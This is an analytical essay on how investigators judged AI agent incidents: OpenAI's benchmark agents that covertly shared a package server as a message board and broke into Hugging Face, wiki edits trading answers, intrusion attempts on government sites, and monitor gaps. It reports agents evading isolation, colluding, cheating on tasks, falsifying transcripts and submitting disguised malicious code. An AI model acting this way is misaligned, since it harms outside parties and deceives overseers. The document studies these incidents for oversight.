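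Anthropic has agreed to some of what METR proposed. It signed an initial eight-week agreement for an investigation of separate incidents in its own security tests. The agreement gives METR access to staff, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR could use those transcripts as a historical baseline to help judge whether the misconduct was new. It could also start reruns from realistic situations in the transcripts where nothing went wrong.

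## Inside investigation of an incident: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On July 29, 2026, the day after METR published its proposals, it agreed with OpenAI to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report.

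OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve hidden data. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other. However, they all installed software from the same Artifactory package server, and some of them found they could leave notes there. METR counted about 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the benchmark scored their answers. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

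### Three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring raised three alerts about these agents, two of them before the attack.

| Date | What set off the alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A port sweep in the research network | A hacking test whose agents used the package server as a message board | Let the test continue |
| July 5 | The package server had failed late on July 4 | Accounts, scripts and settings that nobody had authorised | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on July 7 |
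| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls by the package server's accounts | Agents from the same benchmark inside OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests that day |

In a port sweep, a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided this one was no reason to stop the test. OpenAI hasn't published their reasons, but they may have compared the sweep with agents' usual behaviour in a hacking test, which includes scanning networks. The test's rules would have been a better reference. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone on its assigned target, so the agents broke the rules by sharing a message board, even if their scanning was normal.

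The second alert began as a reliability problem. While restoring the server, responders found an administrator account they had not created. This comparison required knowing which accounts and settings OpenAI had approved, but no record of a normal week, and it quickly showed that someone or something had taken control of the server. OpenAI then closed the security hole but did not address the agents' habit of communicating, because the response leaders did not realise what the message board meant. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), another internal team had seen an agent use the board and reach the internet in late May.

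The agents' heavy use of the server caused the July 4 outage, so an analyst should not dismiss the unusual traffic around that date as a reaction to an outside event.

The third alert concerned requests about accounts and permissions. A package server's accounts have a narrow job, so their normal behaviour is probably much easier to define than that of an agent in a hacking test. Even so, responders did not begin stopping the tests until about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, according to OpenAI's event table.

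None of these alerts revealed the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 20, while following up the third alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and the address of OpenAI's package server appeared in Hugging Face's own investigation. The two companies made the connection by matching identifiers in their records, without comparing either set of records with a baseline. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

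### The search for a normal period

An investigator who wanted to know what changed on July 11, when the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers, would have struggled to find a clean baseline. June is unsuitable because the agents were already using a message board. According to OpenAI, agents first asked for help on the package server on May 12 and first used the server to reach the internet on May 26. The research model behind most of the attack was also in training while the board existed, so its agents might have learned to look for one. Logs from a week without a board would then still record agents with that habit.

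An earlier baseline doesn't solve the problem. Agents first wrote a file to the server on April 20, and a baseline from before then would mostly record older models doing other tasks, so any difference from July could come from the change of model.

The period just after OpenAI rebuilt the server on July 6, which erased the old messages, could serve as a baseline, but it would be only about three hours long. The first runs in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and agents had reached the internet again by 00:06 on July 8. The baseline would also not be entirely clean, because agents had tried and failed to reach outside addresses on July 6.

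Even the starting time of the new message board depends on the definition. OpenAI's event table dates the first write to 16:01 on July 8, but METR dates the first message on the main board to about 23:00. The two times probably refer to the same agent, which spent about seven hours testing what it could write to the server before using it to ask for help. METR also found an earlier, less popular board, which was active by 17:00. A baseline that ended at 23:00 would therefore include several hours of unauthorised communication.

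The contents of the server show how severe contamination can be. The part that agents used as a board contained about 18.8 million entries besides the messages. From a random sample, METR estimates that more than 90% of these came from agents cheating on hacking tasks and less than 5% from ordinary use. Even robust statistics such as the median fail at that level of contamination. A detector trained on these entries would treat cheating as normal and might flag an agent for just installing software.

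The outside investigators had even less to use as a baseline. OpenAI set the period to be investigated as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators received were from July 7 or later. The one earlier transcript, from June 26, already showed an agent finding a message board. The agreed questions also did not cover whether the misconduct was part of a broader pattern. METR could therefore describe what the agents did in July, but not how much their behaviour had changed.

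### More agents and more messages

The number of messages on the board peaked on July 11. OpenAI had launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, so some of the increase came from having more agents. METR's charts give messages per hour, not per agent-hour, so they don't show whether each agent became more active.

The fall in activity on the board is just as easy to misread, because most of it happened before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. METR suspects that some outside process ended these runs, but doesn't know which one. Someone who compared July 11 with July 14 would wrongly attribute the decline to the lockout.

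The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents the analyst counts. About 700 of the 1,200 agents (58%) joined, but some of the 1,200 had stopped before the attack began, and others arrived as it was ending. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. More than 90% of them joined, which is a better estimate of how likely an agent was to join if it had the chance.

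Counting raw log entries would have been even more misleading. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the board, but these contained just over 70,000 messages and files. Agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and the pieces made up 87% of all entries. A chart of entries per hour would mainly show when agents were sharing files.

The same is true of the share of communication devoted to the attack. On the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of messages and files concerned Hugging Face. Among the messages that an AI classifier rated as very important, about 90% did. Both numbers are useful, but an investigator who compared the 60% figure at one time with the 90% figure at another would see an increase caused only by the change of measure.

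### Why the hardest tasks dominated the board

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI.

Unsolved tasks were about 47 times as likely as other tasks to appear on the board. If agents discussed 100 different tasks, for example, 93 of the 198 unsolved tasks would have appeared (47%), compared with 7 of the other 700 (1%). The ratio does not depend on the number of tasks discussed, but because the 93% figure is rounded, it could be anywhere from about 44 to 51.

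One important strength of the comparison is that OpenAI classified the tasks by the results of earlier attempts, so what agents did on the board in July could not affect the labels. The comparison also fits the agents' reasoning, in which they often mentioned that a task seemed impossible.

But the ratio of 47 is per task and doesn't account for how long agents worked. An agent that solves its task stops, while an agent with an impossible task may continue for days, which gives it much more time to find the board and write about its problem. If agents spent five times as many hours on the average unsolved task as on the average solved one, the ratio per agent-hour would be about 9. That would still be a large difference, but part of the original figure would reflect time spent rather than a stronger tendency to cheat. OpenAI hasn't published the hours per task needed to calculate the actual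 ratio per agent-hour.

The label "unsolved" also doesn't identify exactly which tasks are impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22% that no model solved. Either their estimate is too high or models got the right answer to some impossible tasks by other means. If agents given such tasks also cheated more, the contrast between possible and impossible tasks could differ from the one OpenAI reported.

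### A flat rate with rising severity

OpenAI also looked for early signs of the behaviour during the research model's training. It used AI monitors to search the model's visible reasoning for unauthorised communication between agents. In one training run, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat, but the more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply.

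An alarm on the overall rate would have missed this change because it would have counted a note an agent left for itself in a shared folder the same as stolen answers passed to another agent. OpenAI could see the increase only after separating the cases by severity and charting the serious ones on a larger scale.

A different measure, the rate at which agents probed off-limits parts of their environment, would have given an earlier warning. OpenAI found that this probing increased during training and that training sometimes rewarded it. Agents probed especially often when the tools they were supposed to use were missing or broken. The increase could therefore have come from later parts of training containing more tasks with broken tools, even if agents reacted to each such task in the same way as before. OpenAI could check this by charting the rate separately for tasks with working and broken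 tools.

The published charts cover only training that contributed to the model behind the attack. A matching chart for a model that took no part in the attack would show whether the rise was a warning sign or something that happens in most training runs. OpenAI also chose what to measure after it knew how the incident had ended, so the charts are better evidence of how the behaviour developed than of how well the same measures would predict the next incident.

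### How the choice of transcripts changed the evidence

The outside investigators first received about 80 transcripts, and later about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen them by searching for words connected with the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web address. This is a sensible way to find out what attackers did, but it can't show how common attacking was, because nearly every agent in transcripts chosen for mentioning the attack will look like an attacker. The search can also miss agents that helped in less obvious ways.

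To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to any of the roughly 285 transcripts. OpenAI searched again and found six. With only 15 messages, both results are very uncertain, since three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of about 7% to 45%. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. After allowing for matches the search had missed, it estimated the share at roughly 30%.

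The investigators had thus been working with less than a third of the attack-related activity. They had planned to publish with a warning about this, but OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time the search was for any mention of the message board, so it selected agents that had found the board, whether or not they had joined the attack.

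METR repeated its test on the combined collection of about 1,300 transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages, and for six of the other seven it could identify only the agent. Some transcripts broke off early, and others had lost short periods when an agent's environment was reset. From this, METR concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The 95% confidence interval for 93 out of 100 is about 86% to 97%.

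This tracing test is a good idea for any investigation with two overlapping records. It requires only a random sample from one record and a search for the same events in the other. But sampling messages at random gives the most weight to agents that write a lot, and it can't reveal a missing agent that read the board and never wrote on it. The test also covers only one board. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the package server, but METR did not check that estimate carefully.

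The larger collection included transcripts from both the writers and the readers of most messages, so the investigators could follow a request from one agent to another and reconstruct how large joint projects had developed. They also became more confident that a name on the board usually referred to a single agent. But agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so the investigators could not trust the record of every action.

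### Reconstructing when things happened

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run started and ended, but not when each action took place. Without those times, an investigator can't tell which of two agents had an idea first, or whether a burst of activity came before or after an event.

METR solved this by looking for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking a clock. It then estimated the times in between by assuming every step took equally long. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 50 and 10:20 at step 90, METR would date step 70 to 10:10. The estimate will be wrong if one of those steps ran a program for 15 minutes.

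To check the method, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. This test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together, so the hidden ones had near neighbours. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. Ten of these fell between known times, and METR's estimates for them were within a few minutes.

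Errors of that size hardly matter for a chart of messages per hour, but they matter much more for claims about who influenced whom, because an agent can read and copy a message within seconds. One event appeared to predate the board, which METR attributes to a likely data error.

METR also examined whether a group of agents had crashed their own runs on July 9. An agent had warned others to stop a risky experiment because the agents trying it had gone silent. METR found that seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before this warning. In the surrounding 16 hours, no more than four agents stopped in any other five-minute interval.

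This is close to a placebo test. Sixteen hours contain 192 separate five-minute intervals, and the suspect one had the highest count. The warning had pointed the investigators to that interval before they counted anything. If nothing unusual had happened, the chance of that interval having the highest count would be about 1 in 192.

The result still doesn't prove that the experiment stopped the agents. A fault on a shared server could have ended seven runs at once, and METR did not confirm the cause of each stop. The result also depends on the comparison period. Many more agents stopped together at several later times, including the mass exit on July 12, so seven was not the highest count of the week. The surrounding hours are probably the fairer comparison, because the number of running agents was more similar.

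### When AI agents analyse the logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not read them in six days. They gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 in computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR considers the agents much less reliable than human researchers.

Some of the analysis agents' mistakes directly affected comparisons. One agent left out a large amount of data when it made a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another compared two collections of transcripts and reported several differences that did not exist. The second error is particularly dangerous in an investigation that depends on finding differences between logs, because a false difference looks the same as a real one.

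Investigators could measure this problem with another placebo test, in which they randomly split one collection of transcripts into two halves and ask the analysis agent how the halves differ. Any systematic difference it reports is probably invented or due to chance. If the agent usually finds five differences between random halves, finding five between a baseline and an incident is not evidence of a real difference. Investigators could also require the agent to quote the logs for every difference it claims, and use a separate program to count how often the pattern occurs in each collection.

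Simple searches also produced errors. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct. It returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. People could check all ten, but they couldn't do that for results that covered hundreds of agents, such as the classification of messages by topic. That classifier was so bad at separating two kinds of cheating that METR merged them into one category.

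These errors may also be biased in one direction. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that even the first account may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the submission. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Running the same searches with a model from another company would be a useful check.

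### Would today's monitors have caught it?

OpenAI was already using AI monitors to read the visible reasoning of many of its agents, but it acknowledges that the monitors did not run on these tests. It says its current monitors would have detected the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Agents first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11, so the page would have come by early July 10.

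This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. However, the test was not fair, because during its investigation OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitor better at recognising the kinds of behaviour that had occurred in the incident. A better test would run the unchanged monitor on an incident that OpenAI had not studied when improving it.

The claim also lacks a false alarm rate. If serious misconduct is rare in most weeks, even a low rate could mean that most pages are false alarms, and after months of these, staff might not take the first page of a real incident seriously.

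A page on July 9 or 10 would still have come after other warnings to OpenAI. Staff had seen the message board in late May, and the port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its summary that they "should have". People saw some of the signs and let the tests continue or resume, so detection was only part of the problem.

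OpenAI has since changed the rule for responders: for the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This might have prevented the attack if it had applied in June, depending on what counts as a false alert. The responders on June 27 attributed the port sweep to a hacking test, and under the new rule someone could still close the alert for that reason. The rule will work better if responders have to show that the agents stayed within the limits of their task, as well as where the activity came from.

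### The agents that never found the board

Nobody has published a comparison between the 1,200 agents that used the message board and the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched in the same tests. METR analysed only agents that had found the board, so its data can show what they did there but not how they differed from the other agents or what they would have done without the board.

One of OpenAI's charts does count the other agents, because it gives the share of agents that used the board at each level of reasoning effort. This share rose with reasoning effort. Longer reasoning might make agents more willing to break rules, or it might just give them more time to find the board. An agent with a 1% chance of finding the board in any hour has about a 10% chance over 10 hours and a 63% chance over 100. The chart also doesn't show what the other agents did.

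This leaves open how much the board contributed to the attack. Agents working alone might also have tried to break into outside systems, but with less success. METR argues that the group reached goals a single agent could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for others. This argument is convincing for the projects that needed several agents, but it doesn't show how often isolated agents attempted something similar. OpenAI's later comparison of research and production set-ups, described above, doesn't show this either, because it didn't vary whether agents could communicate.

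An analyst could get a better answer from the existing logs. OpenAI often gave the same task to several agents, so the analyst could pair agents that had the same model, task, launch time and reasoning limit, but only one of which found the board. The analyst would then count the actions outside the task per agent-hour in each group. The agents that never found the board would make a good comparison group in one respect, because they had little contact with the others and so there would be little interference.

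The main difficulty is that many agents found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so they were probably more inclined to break rules from the start. To account for this, the analyst should also compare the two groups over the hours before the first agent in each pair found the board, as in difference-in-differences. If the gap between the groups grew from twofold to tenfold soon afterwards, the board would be a much more likely cause than the agents' earlier inclinations.

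Agents that found the board but refused to join the attack would be worth studying too. OpenAI quotes several that called it unethical, but doesn't say how many refused. METR's figures suggest that they were a small minority, since fewer than 10% of the 533 agents on the board before the attack stayed out of it. Comparing their tasks, their remaining time and the first messages they read with those of the agents that joined might show why they refused.

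## Reconstructions from public records: a German wiki, web-scanning logs and Moltbook

People outside an AI company usually have no transcripts, so they have to work from the traces that agents leave on other people's computers, such as wiki edits, server log entries or social network posts. In September 2026, outsiders used such traces to uncover agent activity that OpenAI had not disclosed, some of it from months before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

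### A wiki with almost no normal activity

After that attack became public, four researchers went looking for other AI agents on the open internet. Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they asked a language model what kinds of old websites agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included early wikis. This led them to DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes how agents used the wiki to trade answers to timed research questions, although they were supposed to read web pages but not write to them. A shared page of answers was very useful because many agents received questions that others had already answered. One of the four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, according to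 Reuters.

Before the agents arrived, people had edited the wiki 20 times in a decade. At that rate, one would expect 0.16 edits in the 30 days from May 24, when agents first wrote to the wiki, to June 22, when they stopped. The researchers attribute about 17,000 edits to agents, nearly all from those 30 days, or about 100,000 times the expected number. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* gives the earlier activity as about 10 edits in 20 years, which would make the ratio more than 400,000. When a baseline is close to zero, a difference of a few events can change the ratio greatly, so it's better to report the two counts than to divide them.

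A near-zero baseline makes incidents easy to detect. If edits were independent, two would fall on the same day about once in 180 years. Human edits aren't independent, since one person may fix several pages in an evening, but no plausible amount of clustering would produce hundreds a day. There was also no crowd of ordinary users from which the analyst had to separate the agents.

However, this baseline covers only the wiki, so it shows that the agents were new to the site but not that their behaviour had changed. They may have done the same thing elsewhere for months. Agents had already made test edits on another public wiki on May 11.

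### The rise and the reaction to the moderator

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Began posting lists of links on DSEWiki | |
| June 2 | | A moderator noticed the pages and began deleting them |
| June 16 | Posted far more, and began writing messages to each other | |
| June 19 | Noticed the deletions and began making backup pages | |
| June 21 | | Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses first appeared |
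| June 22 | Stopped editing | |
| July 1–2 | Made a last burst of edits on a different topic | |

Agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16, or nearly 1,900 a day, which was at least ten times the daily average over the previous 23 days. They made about 4,000 edits on all other days combined, so that earlier average was at most about 170 a day.

Some of the edits in that last week were reactions to the moderator. Business Today (2026) reports that agents created about 400 pages a day while the moderator deleted about 100, and says this happened in the five days after June 19. But the edits stopped on June 22, so the five days must include some days from before the backups began. Agents also replaced the wiki's front page with their own links and the moderator restored it, nine times according to Gulf News.

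The backups can't have caused the jump, because it came three days before the agents noticed the deletions. They probably don't account for most of the later activity either. If all 400 new pages a day had been backups made in one edit each, they would have made up about a fifth of the daily edits. The share could be larger if agents kept updating the backups. Since the researchers published their data and many backup pages have recognisable names, an analyst could count the edits with and without the backups.

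The cause of the jump on June 16 is harder to determine. OpenAI may have launched more agents or given them a new batch of questions, or the same number of agents may have found a better use for the wiki. The change from lists of links to messages suggests that the agents' behaviour changed as well as their number, though a new kind of task could also explain it. To find out, an analyst would need the rate per agent-hour, but outsiders don't know how many agents were running. The edits carry more than 3,700 different names, or about five edits per name, but one agent may have used several names.

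### Why the published totals differ

The published totals range from 15,000 to 18,000, mostly because they count different things. The figure of about 18,000 on collusion.wiki counts posts by agents and seems to include the other wikis they used. The figure of about 17,000 counts only edits on DSEWiki that appear to come from agents. Reuters reported "more than 15,000" edits on DSEWiki, which is compatible with 17,000 but can seem to contradict it if a headline omits "more than".

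The number of edits also differs from the number of pages, because agents edited some pages many times. The published data includes the moderator's deletions and restorations, so a count of every entry includes the clean-up as well.

Logging rules affect which edits can be counted. DSEWiki keeps every edit of more than 64 characters, and another wiki, Fractal, keeps every edit of more than 100. If agents left notes of about 80 characters on both sites, DSEWiki would have kept them all, while Fractal might have kept none. A comparison of the two wikis should therefore count only edits of more than 100 characters. Even a careful total could miss the shortest messages. The researchers rebuilt most of the deleted pages from the edit history, but a few are lost.

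### Who ran the agents

Many of the agents used names such as "OpenAIResearcher", but these names are weak evidence because a model can be wrong about what it is. In *We found a Chinese fleet* (October 2026), Eicher, Elasky and colleagues described agents on the cloud platform of the Chinese company Tencent that sometimes called themselves Claude, the name of Anthropic's models. The researchers think the agents were probably mistaken.

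Network addresses are harder to get wrong. On DSEWiki, 98.5% of the agents' edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which OpenAI uses to train and run models. Many other companies also use Azure, so the addresses narrow the possibilities but don't identify the company. The timing of page requests is a better clue. Within minutes of an edit, a tool that ChatGPT uses to open web pages had usually requested the same page. This tool made 380,901 requests to the wikis in June. Ordinary ChatGPT users cause such requests all the time on Wikipedia, but almost nobody visited DSEWiki, so the requests there are strong evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models.

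That still leaves open whether OpenAI or one of its customers ran the agents. The researchers attributed them to OpenAI, arguing that six weeks of activity on this scale would be expensive for a customer and that OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked some of what a customer's agents tried. The second argument assumes that the safeguards work. OpenAI has since confirmed that the agents were its own.

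### Did OpenAI stop the agents?

On June 21, people began viewing the agents' pages from 13 addresses registered to OpenAI. The next day, the edits stopped. The researchers conclude that OpenAI probably intervened, and Willison writes that the activity ended "presumably because OpenAI shut them down".

The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. Agents had edited the wiki on 26 of the previous 30 days, so one day without edits would not have been unusual, but this gap lasted more than a week. If the stop had been unrelated to the visit and equally likely on any of 30 days, the chance of it falling on the day after the first visit would have been about 1 in 30.

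The moderator probably didn't cause the stop either. Similar agent activity on an unrelated website, described below, collapsed on the same day, and the wiki's moderator couldn't have caused that. The shared timing suggests a cause on OpenAI's side.

Staff may have seen the pages and shut the agents down, but there are other explanations. The test or training run may have been due to end on June 22, and staff may have looked at the wiki while reviewing the run's results. The scheduled end of the run would then explain both the visit and the stop. Or staff may have blocked the agents from writing to the wiki but let them carry on with their questions. The edits alone can't show which explanation is right, because they would stop whether the agents were blocked or shut down.

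The access logs might help. If ChatGPT's tool kept requesting pages from the wikis at the old rate after June 22, the agents were probably still running. OpenAI's schedule for the run would be better evidence. The edits of July 1 and 2 show that, whatever OpenAI did, at least some agents could write to the wiki afterwards.

The visits are better evidence of what OpenAI knew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, concludes from them and other evidence that the company knew about the wiki before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The registered addresses support the claim that some employees had seen the pages by then, regardless of who or what stopped the edits, but they don't show who else in the company learned of the wiki. Willison quotes a Reuters story from September 4 in which unnamed sources said that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which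 could mean June or August.

The number of visitors is less certain than the date. Besides the 13 registered addresses, the researchers attribute 42 others to OpenAI employees because their browsing looked very similar. This is a reasonable guess, but other curious readers might browse the wiki in a similar way.

### Finding agents in a busy public service

Urlquery.net is a security service that opens a web address in an isolated browser and publishes a report of what happened. Many people use it to check suspicious links, so an analyst can't treat all its traffic as coming from agents, as one can on DSEWiki. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, picked out about 30,000 scans between November 2025 and September 2026 that may have come from agents. The study is from Transluce, a nonprofit that works on the oversight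 of AI systems.

The scans stood out because they sought data that someone checking a suspicious link would have no reason to want. On March 6, a user of the service tried to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics, first with a direct request and then, as each attempt failed, in more elaborate ways. From mid-April, thousands of scans had the same unusual form as the last of these attempts. Many of them sought data from the same sources as the agents on DSEWiki, and the number of these scans fell sharply on the day the wiki edits stopped.

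For November 2025, the researchers found only bursts of simpler requests, for theme park statistics and Thai government data. They are less sure than they are for some other scans that these requests came from the same agents, or from agents of this kind at all.

This way of finding agents will mostly find those that do something odd, because an agent that makes one plain request looks like a person. Cable and colleagues describe a progression from simple lookups in November to hacking attempts in May and June. They say this is consistent with agents learning the behaviour during training, but does not prove it. Part of the progression could come from the agents getting harder questions, and part from the search itself, if agents also made simple requests in May that nobody could tell from ordinary use.

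### Firm links and weak ones

In three cases the agents went beyond retrieving data and tried to break into the site that held it. Cable and colleagues directly link two of these cases to the agents on DSEWiki. Outside researchers later examined scans of a United Nations statistics site and of US government sites.

| Activity in the public records | Evidence that links it to OpenAI | OpenAI's reported response |
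|---|---|---|
| Attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library, May 25–26 | No direct link to the DSEWiki agents | – |
| Attempt on Data USA, a public statistics site, May 28 | Same targets, tactics and timing as the DSEWiki agents | – |
| Attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, June 20–21 | Same targets, tactics and timing as the DSEWiki agents | Acknowledged its agents' involvement in intrusions at Australian government sites |
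| About 16,500 scans of UN trade statistics, April 13–June 19 | Shared network addresses and matching links on a related wiki | Reviewing the findings |
| Access to US Commerce Department and SEC sites | Public scanning and archive records | Confirmed, but found only public information accessed |
| Attempt on a US Education Department site | Public scanning and archive records | Investigating |

*OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) starts its chain of attribution with two scans on the evening of June 6. Forty minutes after the second scan, an agent created a page on a related wiki that listed the exact links the scans had used. Agents used 54 Azure addresses for this page and for other edits and searches about the UN site, and 45 of those addresses had also been used to edit DSEWiki.

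The overlap of 45 out of 54 is strong evidence because Azure customers share a very large pool of addresses, and hardly any of them had a reason to edit a dormant wiki. The link between the scans and the wiki page is weaker because urlquery publishes its reports, so one agent could have copied the links from another operator's scans. However, it would have had only forty minutes to do so, and some of the scans carried labels that referred to ChatGPT or OpenAI. The conclusion that OpenAI's agents were "highly likely" responsible seems fair. OpenAI told reporters that it was reviewing the findings and that its full review of such cases could take months, according to Infobae's *Agentes de OpenAI escanearon un sitio de la ONU* (2026).

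The records from the US government sites come partly from a Portuguese web archive with a feature that fetches pages on request. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used these records to find two more failed attempts, one on the Education Department and one on Canada's national archives. Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the visits to the Commerce Department and the SEC, the US financial regulator. Transluce had stressed that it could not attribute all the records to OpenAI.

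Public records can also make an incident look milder than it was. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any of the three earlier attempts had succeeded, but warned that urlquery users can keep scans private and that agents may have used other routes. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into government systems. Infobae reports that the agents tried four government sites and succeeded at one, where they wrote files to an internal server of the public health system. The two accounts probably overlap. If they do, Cable and colleagues had found the incident but could not see its most serious part in the public records.

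### Searching for more of the same

Volunteers began looking for more sites within hours of the DSEWiki report, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Researchers had found 12 more within days, Fortune (2026) reported. The obvious method is to search the web for the names and phrases that agents used on DSEWiki, and to check other sites' logs for the same network addresses.

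This finds sites quickly, but they will tend to resemble the first one. Gulf News reports that only about half of the accounts on DSEWiki had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI. If agents elsewhere chose names in the same way, a search for "OpenAI" would miss about half of them and nearly all the agents of any other company. A list of sites found this way can't show that the problem is mostly OpenAI's, because the search was for OpenAI's agents. Transluce's later *Incident Investigations* includes cases on urlquery for which the model and its operator are unknown, and one in which models from three other developers tried to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs.

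We can estimate how much a search has missed by running a second, different search and comparing the results. For example, if a search for known names finds 20 sites, a search for known addresses finds 15, and 10 sites are on both lists, then the second search found half of the first one's sites. It may therefore have found about half of all the sites, which would make the total about 30, including the 25 that the two searches found between them. This calculation assumes the searches are independent. If both work best on agents like those on DSEWiki, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

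Searches for known marks can also produce false matches, since people write "test link" on wikis too. Researchers can measure this by running the same search on pages from 2015, when there were no such agents and any match must therefore be false.

The owner of a site can look for agents without relying on such marks, but this takes much more work on a busy site. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, describes its investigation in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026). It found edits that it believes came from OpenAI's agents, almost all on pages meant for testing. It also found millions of automated requests. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) gives Wikipedia's traffic as up to 15 billion page views a month. Requests and page views are different units, but five million requests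 would be only about 0.03% of that number, so agents that would have been obvious on DSEWiki could easily go unnoticed on Wikipedia.

Two other measures were more useful than the total. The first was whether the edits had been approved. Wikipedia requires the operators of automated accounts to disclose them and get approval. Nobody had sought approval for these, so even a few edits would have broken the rules. The second was activity on smaller parts of the site. Agents sent hundreds of thousands of queries to a specialised database service, which may have contributed to a partial outage there in May.

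The foundation found no evidence that agents used its sites to coordinate. It focused on agents operated by OpenAI, so its findings provide little evidence about other operators' agents. It also said that attributing the activity was difficult, and few small sites have security staff who could do this work.

### Moltbook and the question of who was posting

On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, outsiders had the opposite problem. The accounts were supposed to be agents, but outsiders didn't know how many of the posts came from people.

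Anyone with an account's access key could post in its name, as Li points out, so the public record of a post doesn't show whether a person or a model wrote it. Researchers who examined the network's first three days concluded that they could not reliably tell the two apart. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute investigated several of the most widely shared screenshots, which had led to headlines about conscious AI. Some came from human marketers' accounts, and others showed posts that did not exist on the site.

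Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* argues that people can't have written all the comments, because there were too many, posted too quickly. It adds that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a person. Both points can be true, because posts that spread widely are a highly selected sample. If people wrote 1% of all posts, but their posts were a hundred times as likely to spread as the rest, they would have written about half of the famous ones. Judging the network by its famous posts would be the same mistake as starting an investigation from the tallest spike on a chart.

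Li labelled regular posters as scheduled agents and irregular ones as prompted by people. Posting rhythm reflects what triggered a post, which may not show who decided its content. A person can write detailed instructions for an agent that then posts every four hours. An agent that answers replies as they arrive will look irregular, even if nobody is steering it. If a person occasionally posts through an agent's account, a single label for the account will be wrong for some posts.

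### An outage as a natural experiment

The 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook was a natural experiment that could test the labels, because it changed conditions for every account at once without any action by the researchers. If the regular accounts run on schedules and the irregular ones depend on people, the two groups should return differently when the site reopens.

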